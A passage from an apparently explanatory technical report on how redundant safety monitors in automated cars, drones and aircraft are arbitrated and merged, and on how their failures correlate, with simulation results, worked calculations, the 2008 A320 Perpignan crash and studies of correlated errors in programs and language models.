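The design keeps part of the veto rule, since a single world model is enough to make a trajectory's estimated risk unreasonable. But the arbiter doesn't have to act immediately, because a ghost object may disappear in the next cycle, or the current channel may also detect the danger and change its plan. If neither happens, the arbiter tries another complete channel before it resorts to emergency braking.

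The preferences can also change during a journey. Each time a channel's last safe intervention time drops below the required level, the arbiter can shorten that channel's consideration time. If repeated drops shorten one channel's time from 1.8 to 1.2 seconds, the arbiter will then prefer a channel with 1.5 seconds. Hanselaar and colleagues switched this feature off because their simulations were too short to test it.

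One example of the rules involves a pedestrian who is about to cross the road. The first of two channels is driving the car, but its world model places the pedestrian far from the road. The second channel correctly places the pedestrian close to the road and predicts the crossing. In the second channel's world model, the first channel's trajectory reaches the risk threshold in 1.8 seconds, and its last safe intervention time is 1.6 seconds.

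The second channel has a consideration time of 1.5 seconds, so the arbiter waits. A tenth of a second later, the first channel still has the pedestrian in the wrong place, and its last safe intervention time has fallen to 1.5 seconds. The arbiter switches to the second channel, and the car continues safely. If the second channel had lacked a safe plan, the arbiter would have kept waiting until 0.4 seconds were left and then braked hard.

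### Simulated errors in one channel and in two

Hanselaar and colleagues compared the Safety Shell with four other designs in a simulator:

- A single channel drives without any check.
- A monitor with its own world model checks the main channel and triggers a fallback that brakes and ends the journey.
- A fused world model lets the main channel plan only in space that two world models both report as free, with a similar fallback.
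- An RSS design checks the main channel against two extra world models and restricts its commands if it breaks the RSS safety distances.

The researchers tested the Safety Shell with two channels and with three. The third channel was less capable and could not drive faster than 50 kilometres per hour. In each test, they inserted an error, and they usually repeated the run at 18 speeds from 29 to 90 kilometres per hour. They measured how often the car collided and how often it reached its goal within a reasonable time, their measure of availability.

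When only the first channel was wrong, the single-channel car crashed in 78% of the runs with a wrong prediction and in all the others. None of the other designs crashed, but their availability differed greatly. This table also includes the tests in which the second channel reported a pedestrian who wasn't there:

| Error | Single channel | Monitor and fallback | Fused world model | RSS | Safety Shell, 2 channels | Safety Shell, 3 channels |
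|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | 22% | 0% | Not tested | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Missed object | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong location | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dangerous trajectory | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Ghost pedestrian in the lane | Not affected | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Ghost pedestrian at a left turn | Not affected | 0% | 100% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

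For the ghost in the lane, the monitor design and the RSS design both braked at 8 metres per second squared, while the Safety Shell braked at 0.2 and the fused world model at 0.6. The difference affects safety as well as comfort when a car is close behind.

The researchers then gave the first two channels the same error. Each cell shows collisions, followed by availability:

| Shared error | Single channel | Monitor and fallback | Fused world model | RSS | Safety Shell, 2 channels | Safety Shell, 3 channels |
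|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | 78%, 22% | 72%, 0% | Not tested | 0%, 100% | 72%, 28% | 0%, 94% |
| Missed object | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 0%, 50% | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| Wrong location | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| Dangerous trajectory | 100%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 50% | 0%, 50% | 0%, 100% |

The Safety Shell with two channels crashed as often as the monitor-and-fallback design. When both channels missed the same object, the risk calculation could not account for it. The RSS design and the three-channel Safety Shell avoided every collision because each had a third world model that the researchers had left intact. In these tests, the number of collisions depended mostly on whether any world model was correct, and the method of arbitration made little difference. The Safety Shell has a clearer advantage in availability,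 because it can switch to another complete planner.

Even that advantage is partly due to how the researchers set up the comparison. The monitor design scored 0% throughout because it ends the journey whenever it intervenes. The Safety Shell can brake and then resume, which it did when another vehicle merged into its lane. Hanselaar and colleagues acknowledge that designers could add the same ability to the monitor and the fused world model.

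In some tests, run at only three speeds, the first channel never detected the object and the second detected it only 0.1 to 1.1 seconds before impact. Arbitration did reduce collisions in these tests. The two-channel Safety Shell crashed less often than the monitor design because it could brake while steering away from the object, whereas the monitor design braked along the original path.

Another test shows a limitation of selecting among finished plans. The first channel missed a pedestrian in the car's lane, and the second missed a vehicle in the next lane. Each channel planned a path that was dangerous in the other's world model, so the two-channel Safety Shell had to brake hard before it could pass the pedestrian. The fused world model contained both the pedestrian and the vehicle, and its planner found a fairly comfortable path past them.

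Hanselaar and colleagues write that it would be a fallacy to generalise these results to all driving. Their ten tests covered only six types of error in a handful of scenes. Apart from the inserted errors, every world model perfectly predicted up to three seconds of movement for everything it had detected. This probably makes all the designs that use extra world models look better than they would in practice, since real safety channels tend to have simpler perception than the main one. In a crowded street, small differences between predictions might make nearly every trajectory look risky, and the car could get stuck.

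If all the channels and the emergency manoeuvre carry an immediate unreasonable risk, the arbiter still brakes, even if one channel's plan would do less harm. Hanselaar and colleagues leave this case, and the ethical framework it would need, to future work.

*Evaluation of the Safety Shell Architecture for Automated Driving* (2024) tests the design in a more realistic simulator and reports a significant increase in both safety and availability compared with the individual channels in the tested scenarios. This suggests that the benefit is not limited to the earlier, simplified simulations. But a comparison with channels driving alone is better evidence for having several channels than for this way of choosing between them.

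### Risk tables on NASA's drones

An arbiter can also use risk to choose among emergency actions. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues) describes a NASA system that does this on a small eight-rotor drone. The system runs separately from the commercial autopilot and can command it to land immediately, return to its launch point or an assigned landing site, or hover.

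For the risk of losing control, the system makes two estimates. A network of linked probabilities uses data on the battery, motors, autopilot and wind to estimate how likely the drone is to lose control. Another part of the software predicts where the drone would fall and estimates the chance that it would seriously injure or kill someone there. This depends on how many people are in the area and whether a roof would protect them. A table then gives the action:

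| Probability of losing control | Casualty chance below 25% | 25% to 50% | 50% to 75% | 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Land now | Land now | Land now | Land now |
| 10% to 50% | No action | Return | Return | Land now |
| 1% to 10% | No action | Return | Return | Return |
| Below 1% | No action | No action | No action | Refer to operator |

At one point in a March 2022 test flight, simulated high winds gave the drone a 10% probability of losing control. The chance of a casualty was 31%, so the system recommended returning. A little further on, the probability of losing control was the same, but a building at the predicted crash site would have protected the people inside, so the chance of a casualty fell to zero and the system recommended no action. A monitor that checked only the drone's condition would have made the same recommendation at both points.

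The table is easy to read and test, but its broad bands don't always match the risk. If the drone has a 1% chance of losing control and a crash would have a 25% chance of hurting someone, the overall chance of a casualty is 0.25%, and under the table the drone returns. If those chances are 49% and 24%, the drone takes no action, even though the overall chance is about 12%, or 47 times as high.

The loss-of-control monitor selects an action based on risk. Other monitors check for buildings, lost radio links, poor navigation signals and the edge of the permitted flight area. When monitors select different actions, the system follows a fixed order rather than comparing their risks. Landing immediately comes first, then returning, then hovering.

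Later in the same flight, the drone was close to two buildings while its battery was running low above a populated area. The response to the first risk was to hover, and the response to the second was to land. The system chose landing, but it logged its recommendations without sending them to the autopilot. The researchers had also adjusted the alarm thresholds so that conflicts would occur.

*Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues) reports 54 further flights between July 2022 and October 2023 in which the system did control the autopilot. The drone flew among virtual buildings and virtual crowds. In one flight it hovered twice when it came within 50 feet of a building. It then started to return when the danger to people on the ground became too high, even though another building alert called for a hover. It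 started to land when it was in a narrow gap between two buildings, above a dense crowd.

After each action, the pilot took over and flew the drone past the hazard. The flights showed that the system could identify several hazards at once and reliably issue the command its designers intended. The researchers did not set out to test how the autopilot performed after changing mode, so the flights don't establish whether returning was safe with a building so close. Ancel and colleagues say that the virtual surroundings were good for verifying the software but did not achieve full validation.

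### Learned safety scores

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cross-check could also use a neural network, rather than hand-written formulas, to estimate the risks. They point to RiskNet, which identifies collision risks from the apparent motion in camera images. A learned planner could go further by scoring many candidate trajectories for safety, progress and comfort and combining the scores.

A simple formula for combining them, with every score between 0 and 1, would be

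total = (chance of no collision) × (chance of staying on the road) × (½ progress + ½ comfort).

Multiplying the scores can favor a more dangerous plan, even though any plan that is certain to crash scores zero. Suppose one plan has a 10% chance of a collision and perfect scores for everything else. Its total is 0.90. A second plan has a 0.5% chance of a collision, stays on the road, and scores 0.8 for progress and 0.9 for comfort, which average 0.85. Its total is 0.995 × 0.85 ≈ 0.85, so the planner chooses the first plan, which is 20 times as likely to crash.

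The formula has this effect because it scores a collision no lower than a journey with no progress and no comfort. Subtracting an explicit penalty for collisions solves the problem. If the penalty is 100 times the value of a perfect journey, the first plan scores 1 − 0.10 × 100 = −9 and the second 0.85 − 0.005 × 100 = 0.35. In the encounter with animals in *AutoAgent0*, the planner's original plan also outscored braking, so an arbiter that relies on a combined score needs to account for how heavily that score weights a collision.

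The network's probabilities also have to be accurate. Designers can check this by simulating plans that received the same score and counting the crashes. If the network estimates a 1% chance of a collision, about 100 out of 10,000 plans should crash. But if it estimates a one-in-a-million chance, designers would need about 30 million runs to expect 30 crashes. They can therefore detect that a network badly underestimates large risks much more easily than they can confirm which of two apparently safe plans is safer.

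## Merging the constraints before planning

Designers can also give the planner every monitor's constraints before it starts, so that it searches only for plans all the monitors would accept. An arbiter that chooses among finished plans can reject all of them even though an acceptable plan exists, because no channel proposed it. A planner given the constraints for both the hill and the other aircraft can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, so fewer conflicts reach the arbiter.

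Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System, which protects an aircraft from both the ground and other aircraft. If a low-flying aircraft is about to hit another, the system considers only manoeuvres that would not fly it into the ground. The researchers say this can produce a better manoeuvre than two separate systems would, but greatly increases cost and development time.

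NASA's EVAA uses separate monitors, which are easier to verify and upgrade than an integrated system, but it deals with hazards one at a time. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, EVAA may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary in the process. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids the ground and stays inside the boundary.

### Planning where both systems report free space

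*Systematic False Positive Mitigation in Safe Automated Driving Systems* (Mehmed, Steiner and Causevic, 2020) proposed merging constraints to reduce false alarms in cars. It started from a common design in which a main system plans a trajectory and a monitor with simpler perception calculates where the car can safely go. A checker accepts the trajectory only if it lies entirely within that area. Because the monitor is less precise, it may overestimate the size of a parked car, causing the checker to reject a trajectory that would pass it safely.

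Their solution, which Hanselaar and colleagues call a fused world model, adds an exchange of information before planning:

1. The main system and the monitor each calculate the free space.
2. The monitor sends its result to the main system.
3. The main system keeps only the space that both report as free.
4. It plans a trajectory within that space.
5. The checker tests the trajectory against the monitor's free space, as before.

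A faulty monitor can remove space in step 3, but it can't add space that the main system considers occupied, so it can't lead a working planner into an object the main system has detected. The trajectory may be less comfortable because the planner has less room.

Merging the constraints is a form of the veto rule, since either system can rule out any part of the road. But the planner receives these exclusions in time to plan around them. In simulations by Hanselaar and colleagues, this allowed a car using the fused world model to keep going past ghost pedestrians that made a car with the ordinary monitor design stop.

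In a later report, *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, Mehmed and colleagues show that the design eliminates false alarms as long as the main system and the monitor both work correctly. They use a model checker, a program that searches for proofs about a system's possible behaviour. An expert built the model and its proof in less than a month, and a laptop runs the check in seconds.

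However, the proof assumes that two correctly working systems always leave room for an acceptable trajectory. On a narrow street, an imprecise monitor might leave no gap beside a parked van. Under this assumption, the monitor would count as faulty, although nothing in it has broken. If the planner finds no trajectory, a backup system takes over, so a false alarm can still stop the car. The proof also doesn't cover missed obstacles. If both systems miss a pedestrian, the merged free space includes the pedestrian's position.

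Hanselaar and colleagues add that the planner will drive more conservatively and that engineers may develop the two world models too closely together. The monitor would then be less useful as a separate check.

### Finding the nearest safe command

A safety filter applies the same idea to commands such as acceleration or climb rate. It changes the planner's command only as much as needed to satisfy every constraint. Many filters express these constraints with control barrier functions.

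A barrier function h(x) measures how far the system's state x is inside its safe limits. It is positive inside them, zero on the edge and negative outside. For a drone at height z that must stay above height a, a suitable function is h = z − a. If u is the command and ḣ is the rate at which h changes, the barrier condition is

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the edge, h is not allowed to fall, so the system can't leave the safe region. Further inside, the system may approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. With α(h) = 0.5h, the drone may descend at up to 10 metres per second when it is 20 metres above its limit, at 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres above, and not at all when it reaches the limit.

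With N requirements, designers write one barrier function for each. In every cycle, the filter solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖²

subject to ḣᵢ(x, u) + αᵢ(hᵢ(x)) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N, and u ∈ U.

Here u_des is the desired command and U is the set of commands that the motors or brakes can carry out. If the desired command meets every constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it returns the nearest command that does. In the systems that Hobbs and colleagues consider, each constraint is linear in the command, so finding the nearest command is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly.

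Simplex, by contrast, switches abruptly to its simple controller. Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods on an object accelerating towards a boundary. With Simplex, the object went from full acceleration to full braking, while the filter corrected the command more gradually. The filter was slightly more conservative because it started intervening farther from the boundary.

Whenever the filter changes a command, the new command lies exactly on the edge of what the constraints allow. A small error in the measured height or speed can then put the drone outside its limits, so designers need to add a safety margin.

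### A climb rate that satisfies nobody

The optimisation problem has a solution only if some command meets all the constraints. Suppose a drone is flying up a slope beneath another aircraft and is already at its minimum distance from both. The ground below it rises at 3 metres per second, while the aircraft above climbs at 1 metre per second. If u is the drone's climb rate in metres per second, the terrain constraint is u ≥ 3 and the traffic constraint is u ≤ 1, so no climb rate satisfies both.

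Merging can still help if the planner controls more than the climb rate. Say the drone is moving forward at 15 metres per second and the slope rises 1 metre for every 5 metres travelled. If the drone can slow to 5 metres per second quickly enough, the ground beneath it rises at only 1 metre per second, and climbing at that rate satisfies both constraints. An arbiter choosing between "climb faster" and "climb slower" would never find this solution. It doesn't work for a fixed-wing drone that would stall at such a low speed.

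When no solution exists, designers can relax the constraints by allowing violations and penalising them. Suppose they consider terrain nine times as important as traffic and choose the climb rate that minimises

9(3 − u)² + (u − 1)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives −18(3 − u) + 2(u − 1) = 0, so u = 2.8. This violates both constraints, because the drone climbs 0.2 metres per second too slowly for the terrain and 1.8 too fast for the traffic. A strict ranking with terrain first gives 3 metres per second, which satisfies the terrain constraint and is only slightly worse for the traffic.

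Giving terrain more weight doesn't fully solve the problem. With a weight of w instead of 9, the result is

u = 3 − 2/(w + 1),

which is always below 3. Even a weight of 99 gives 2.98. Squaring makes the penalty for a very small violation almost zero, so the optimiser always accepts a little more danger from the terrain to reduce the larger violation of the traffic constraint. If the designers penalise the violations without squaring them, the total between 1 and 3 is 9(3 − u) + (u − 1) = 26 − 8u. This is lowest at u = 3, the same answer as the ranking.

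The harm done by the compromise depends on what the limits represent. If the terrain limit keeps the drone 50 metres above the ground, climbing 0.2 metres per second too slowly uses up 1 metre of that margin every five seconds, and the other aircraft may soon be gone. But if the drone must climb at 3 metres per second or more to clear a ridge, climbing at 2.8 means it hits the ridge and has also flown too close to the other aircraft for no benefit. Compromise makes sense for comfort or noise, where partly meeting a requirement is still worth something, but it is a poor way to choose between limits that each prevent a collision.

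### Proving that constraints are compatible

Engineers want to know before a flight whether such a conflict can happen. They call constraints compatible in a given state if at least one command satisfies them all. Constraints that can each be satisfied alone may still be incompatible, as in the case of the climbing drone.

Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, use an exact test of whether constraints are compatible at a single state. The test multiplies each constraint by a non-negative number, chosen so that the command cancels out when the constraints are added. The constraints are compatible if and only if no such choice leaves a negative remainder. For the drone, the constraints are u − 3 ≥ 0 and 1 − u ≥ 0. Adding them gives −2 ≥ 0, which is false, so they are incompatible.

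The researchers then prove that fixed upper and lower limits are always compatible if the system can control each limited quantity independently. For a drone that must stay between heights a and b, with α(h) = kh, the two constraints are

u + k(z − a) ≥ 0 and −u + k(b − z) ≥ 0.

Their sum is k(b − a) ≥ 0, which is true whenever the upper limit is above the lower one.

In the climb example, the lower limit rises at 3 metres per second and the upper one at 1, so the sum becomes k(b − a) − 2 ≥ 0. With k = 0.5, the constraints become incompatible once the limits are less than 4 metres apart. If the limits start 20 metres apart, they reach that point after eight seconds. A filter that checks only the current moment would let the drone fly into the narrowing gap, while a planner with a ten-second horizon could turn the drone away.

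The proof by Cohen and colleagues does not account for limits on the command itself. If the drone's motors limit its climb to 2 metres per second, it can't keep up with the slope even when no other aircraft is near.

Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2026) do include such limits in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls*, and they try to establish that the constraints are compatible across a whole region of states. Testing a few states isn't enough to show this. In one of their examples, the command must be between 0 and 0.625 in state 0, and between 3 and 7 in state 3, so each state has commands that satisfy the constraints. But no command works in state 1.5, halfway between them, because one constraint requires at least 1.5 and the other allows at most 1.36.

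The researchers therefore give extra conditions under which testing the corners of a region is enough to cover everything inside it. One method looks for a single command that satisfies every constraint at every corner. If the constraints also curve in the right way between the corners, that command works throughout the region. A computer can do this check once, before the system operates. If the check fails, the constraints may still be compatible, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

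*A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives another sufficient condition for the optimisation problem to have a solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) derives exact conditions for certain groups of constraints in linear systems, where the state changes in proportion to the current state and the command.

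These results are most useful when engineers know the constraints in advance, such as the limits on an aircraft's speed and angle. In traffic, every pedestrian or ghost object adds a constraint that wasn't known when the proof was written. The proofs also assume that the barrier functions describe the real danger correctly, so they can't show which sensor is right when a camera and a radar disagree.

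### Weakening the requirements

If the requirements conflict, the system can weaken them within limits the designers have set. In *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023) developed this method for drones whose safety and mission functions require different actions.

For each requirement, the designers specify an original version and a minimum acceptable version. When no sequence of actions can satisfy both originals, an optimiser predicts what the drone would do and searches for actions that require the least total weakening without going below either minimum. In the climb example, designers could forbid any weakening of the terrain constraint and let the traffic limit rise to 3 metres per second. The drone would then climb at 3 metres per second, without the small terrain violation that the squared penalties caused.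 If the traffic limit could rise only to 2, no solution would exist.

The researchers tested the method in a simulator with two kinds of drone:

- A drone carrying an organ for transplant has to arrive on time, but it also has to land if its battery falls below 40%. The optimiser could lower the battery threshold to 20%, but it could not weaken the delivery requirement.
- A surveillance drone has to stay more than 10 metres from a drone that is chasing it and move away from the edge of its permitted area when it comes within 20 metres. The optimiser could reduce the required distance to 2 metres in both cases.

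An experiment compared weakening with a fixed priority in 25 random scenarios for each drone. The score for each requirement measured how far the drone was from violating it, with negative scores for violations. Weakening gave a better average score across the two requirements in both cases. This is not surprising, since the method is designed to keep the total weakening small, while a fixed priority ignores one requirement completely.

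The worst cases matter more for safety. Weakening always kept the organ drone above its minimum battery requirement, but it sometimes let the surveillance drone come within the minimum 2 metres of the edge. The surveillance drone sometimes reached a position where it could no longer avoid crossing the boundary, so the optimiser had no solution and the system picked one of the conflicting actions. The worst score for the distance requirement was −22, compared with −46 under a fixed priority.

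Chu and colleagues expected weakening to give a stronger guarantee of the minimum requirements, but they report that the results did not support this. They recommend fixed priorities for critical functions such as emergency braking, where even a small loss of performance is unacceptable.

Speed is another limitation. The optimiser took about 0.28 seconds on average, which was fast enough for an autopilot that updated its commands twice a second but would be too slow for the Safety Shell's shorter cycle.

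### A new plan in the example

In the example of three plans and three monitors, each finished plan fails one check. A planner that receives the constraints first can look for a plan that isn't on the list, such as slowing down more gently.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the radar monitor reports an object 80 metres ahead. To stop in time, the car must brake at a rate of at least 20² / (2 × 80) = 2.5 metres per second squared. Suppose also that the camera monitor rejected "Slow down" because that plan braked at 4, but accepts braking of up to 3 because the driver behind can react to that. The planner can then stay in its lane and brake at any rate from 2.5 to 3, and all three monitors will accept the plan. If the object turns out to be a ghost, the car has braked moderately for a moment and can speed up again.

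Braking at 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 67 metres to stop. If the object is 50 metres away, the car would have to brake at 4 metres per second squared, which the camera monitor does not allow. The solid line rules out the other lane, so no plan satisfies all three monitors.

Relaxing the two braking limits with equal squared penalties would give a deceleration of 3.5 metres per second squared. The car would brake too hard for the driver behind and still hit the object at about 7 metres per second. The planner could avoid both dangers by dropping the road-rule constraint and changing lane, but only if the designers had already decided that avoiding a collision matters more than not crossing a solid line.

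## Whether monitors fail independently

If all the monitors miss the same pedestrian, neither a selection rule nor merging the constraints can prevent a collision. In the Safety Shell simulations, the car crashed whenever both of its channels missed the same object.

Voting and cross-checking rely on some components to catch the mistakes of others, so how often monitors fail together matters most for these methods. They work best if errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one monitor does not make a miss by another more likely. When one cause makes several components fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Joint failures matter less when engineers give a veto to a simple monitor they have proved correct, because they then rely less on the other monitors.

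### The cost of shared misses

The voting example had three monitors that each missed 5% of dangerous plans, independently of one another. Suppose instead that a tenth of each monitor's misses have a cause that affects all three. The monitors then miss 0.5% of dangerous plans together, and each misses roughly another 4.5% independently. The miss rates become:

- 0.005 + 0.045³ ≈ 0.51% under the veto rule, where a dangerous plan gets through only if all three monitors miss it
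- 0.005 + 3 × 0.045² × 0.955 + 0.045³ ≈ 1.09% under the majority rule, where two misses are enough

The same calculation works for other shares:

| Share of misses common to all three | Veto rule | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0125% | 0.725% |
| 1% | 0.062% | 0.76% |
| 10% | 0.51% | 1.09% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

When the monitors share a tenth of their misses, the veto rule misses 41 times as many dangers as it would with independent errors, and the majority rule misses 1.5 times as many. The veto rule's miss rate rises more because with independent errors it is the product of three small numbers, whereas a shared miss gets past all three monitors at once. The veto rule still misses fewer dangers than the majority rule, because any dangerous plan that all three monitors miss would also get past a majority vote.

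But the veto rule now reduces misses by a factor of only about 2, down from 58. If 1 plan in 1,000 is dangerous and false alarms stay independent, the veto rule produces about 5,000 extra false alarms for each additional dangerous plan it rejects, up from 4,100.

False alarms can also have common causes. If a tenth of each monitor's false alarms coincide with the others', the majority rule's false-alarm rate rises from 0.03% to 0.12%. The veto rule's rate falls from 2.97% to 2.78%, because three simultaneous false alarms reject one plan instead of three.

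Monitors can fail together even if they share no parts. Suppose each of three monitors misses 1% of dangers in clear weather and 41% in fog, a tenth of all dangers occur in fog, and the monitors' errors are independent in any given weather. Each monitor then misses 5% of dangers overall, and 0.69% of dangers are missed by all three. At least two monitors miss 3.7% of dangers, so a majority vote is only a little better than a single monitor.

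### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers argued about independence long before cars used neural networks. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a voter selects the output that most versions share. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such versions fail independently:

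1. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. It had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other.
2. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, so that the tests would not systematically remove the mistakes the programs had in common.
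3. The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared 241 results with those of a 28th program that they had already tested heavily, and they counted any difference as a failure.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of those.

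Separating the programmers did not prevent their programs from failing on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 71 inputs, and two Irvine programs failed on all of them too. A majority vote among these three would have failed at least as often as the Virginia program alone.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision they had to use for the comparison. Other mistakes looked unrelated but still caused failures on the same inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) developed a formal model to explain this.

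### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own later study, which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs passed acceptance testing.

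In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They added that the later UCLA study had counted identical faults and had not tested whether failures coincided. That study's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers little room to design their programs differently.

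Mark Joseph, one of the critics, objected to the definition of failure. He argued that if two of three programs fail in different ways, the voter finds no majority and so does not pass on a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has also failed if it produces no result when one is needed. Joseph's distinction between a wrong result and no result matters for a car because a voter without a majority can start a fallback, which is usually better than following a dangerous plan.

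A NASA group then repeated the test with 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*). The team included both Knight and one of his critics, John Kelly, which makes it harder to blame the result on either side's methods.

Voting did make the programs more reliable. In the original experiment, a single program failed on average 700 times per million inputs, and a group of three failed about 40 times. In NASA's experiment, the figures were 6,000 and 200. But if the programs in the original experiment had failed independently at the same individual rates, a group of three would have failed only about once per million inputs. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the group's failures by a factor of about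 40.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for the one problem they studied. The programs were a few hundred lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience. Despite the dispute over the experiment, it still shows that separate development does not guarantee independence. The gap between the predicted and actual failure rates probably varies a lot from one problem to another.

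### The loss of an A320 near Perpignan

Physical sensors can also fail together. An Airbus A320 has three sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. The wings stall if this angle gets too large, so in normal operation the flight control computers use the measurements to stop the pilots from raising the nose too far.

On 27 November 2008, an A320 was on a check flight at the end of a lease when it crashed into the sea near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. Code7700's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* reproduces the findings of the BEA, France's air accident investigators:

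- Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors, and water got into two of them.
- At 32,000 feet, the water froze. The two sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, normal angles for cruising flight, and stayed there until the crash. The crew did not notice, and no warning told them.
- At about 3,000 feet, the crew deliberately slowed down to check that the computers would prevent a stall. The computers did not intervene, because the stuck sensors still indicated a cruising angle.
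- At 99 knots, the stall warning sounded. The crew applied full thrust, but the automatic trim had already moved the tail to its full nose-up position. The nose rose to 57 degrees, and the recordings ended 62 seconds after the warning.

The BEA concluded from the stall warning that the third sensor was working. Computers in the A320 family use voting to reject the sensor that differs from the others, according to Grams Luftfartsblogg's *German Investigators Cast Wider Net For Frozen AOA Sensors* (2015). Because the two frozen sensors nearly matched, the computers would have rejected the correct one. The correct sensor was enough to trigger the stall warning but not the stall protection.

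Voting was only one of the causes. The BEA also found that the crew had improvised the check and had no training for such flights. The manufacturer's manual specifies 14,000 feet for the check, and the crew did it about 11,000 feet lower. They might have recovered at the specified altitude.

In 2014, two sensors froze during the climb on another aircraft of the same family. The voting logic again kept both because their values were similar, but instead of missing a real danger, as at Perpignan, the computers later responded to a stall that was not happening. AIN's *Airbus AD Revisited* (2015) describes how the computers pitched the aircraft down. The crew stopped the descent at 27,000 feet, and none of the 109 people on board were hurt.

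### Common-cause failures in four designs

Drago and colleagues also included common-cause failures in their model of a car on a motorway. The three designs that they compared with voting arrange the checker and the fallback differently:

- In the channel-wise design, one monitor checks both the main driving system and the fallback. The car stops after any single failure.
- In the layer-wise design, the main system and the fallback each have their own checker. The car can keep driving after the fallback fails.
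- In AD-EYE, a second channel sets limits for the main system and can hand control to a fallback, but nothing checks the fallback's plan.

In the main comparison, 12.5% of complex component failures were common-cause failures, which disabled at least two of these components at once. A failed component produced dangerous output 30% of the time and otherwise produced no output. The researchers assumed that simple parts, such as voters, fail only independently and only by producing no output. Nothing was repaired during operation.

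The layer-wise design was the safest over 35,000 hours, followed by the channel-wise design, voting with rare disagreements between healthy channels, AD-EYE, and voting with more frequent disagreements. Voting with rare disagreements was initially safer than the channel-wise design. It also kept the car running longest, followed by the layer-wise design.

Over an unlimited period, the order changed. AD-EYE was the most likely to end in a safe stop, followed by the channel-wise design. The layer-wise design and voting with rare disagreements were more likely to end dangerously, because they kept driving with fewer working components.

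The researchers then varied the share of common-cause failures from 5% to about 20%. The designs ranked in the same order by running time, and each one's chance of ending in a safe stop barely changed. Surprisingly, the cars ran longer when more failures were common-cause. The model keeps each component's total failure rate fixed, so when three components fail together, one event replaces three separate ones. The first failure therefore tends to come later.

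This doesn't contradict the arithmetic for the three monitors, because the model describes components that break down at a constant rate, whatever is happening on the road. It doesn't represent working monitors that all miss the same half-hidden pedestrian, so the study is more informative about faults than about insufficiencies. The study also has no case in which all failures are independent, so it can't show how much full independence would help.

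### Correlated errors in learned models

Language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with this. But the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined hundreds of them, including 349 from one public leaderboard and 71 from another. Two of the models, from different companies with no publicly stated relationship, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those questions. If two models chose at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree only a third of the time.

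More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. One plausible reason is that better models no longer make the easy mistakes, and the cases they still get wrong are hard for all of them. If the same is true of driving systems, better monitors would still miss fewer dangers, but a larger share of their misses would coincide.

Using a different kind of model may not make monitors' failures much more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models as automatic graders of text. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when told to avoid a known weakness of that model. The researchers could not determine whether the cause was similar training, over-literal reading, unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human graders.

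These figures do not transfer directly to driving or flight. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and in these tests they all received the same input, while a camera and a radar measure different physical signals. Whether a pedestrian is in the road is also a much clearer question than what grade a text deserves. The three driving systems in the crossroads experiment by Fu and colleagues often made different errors.

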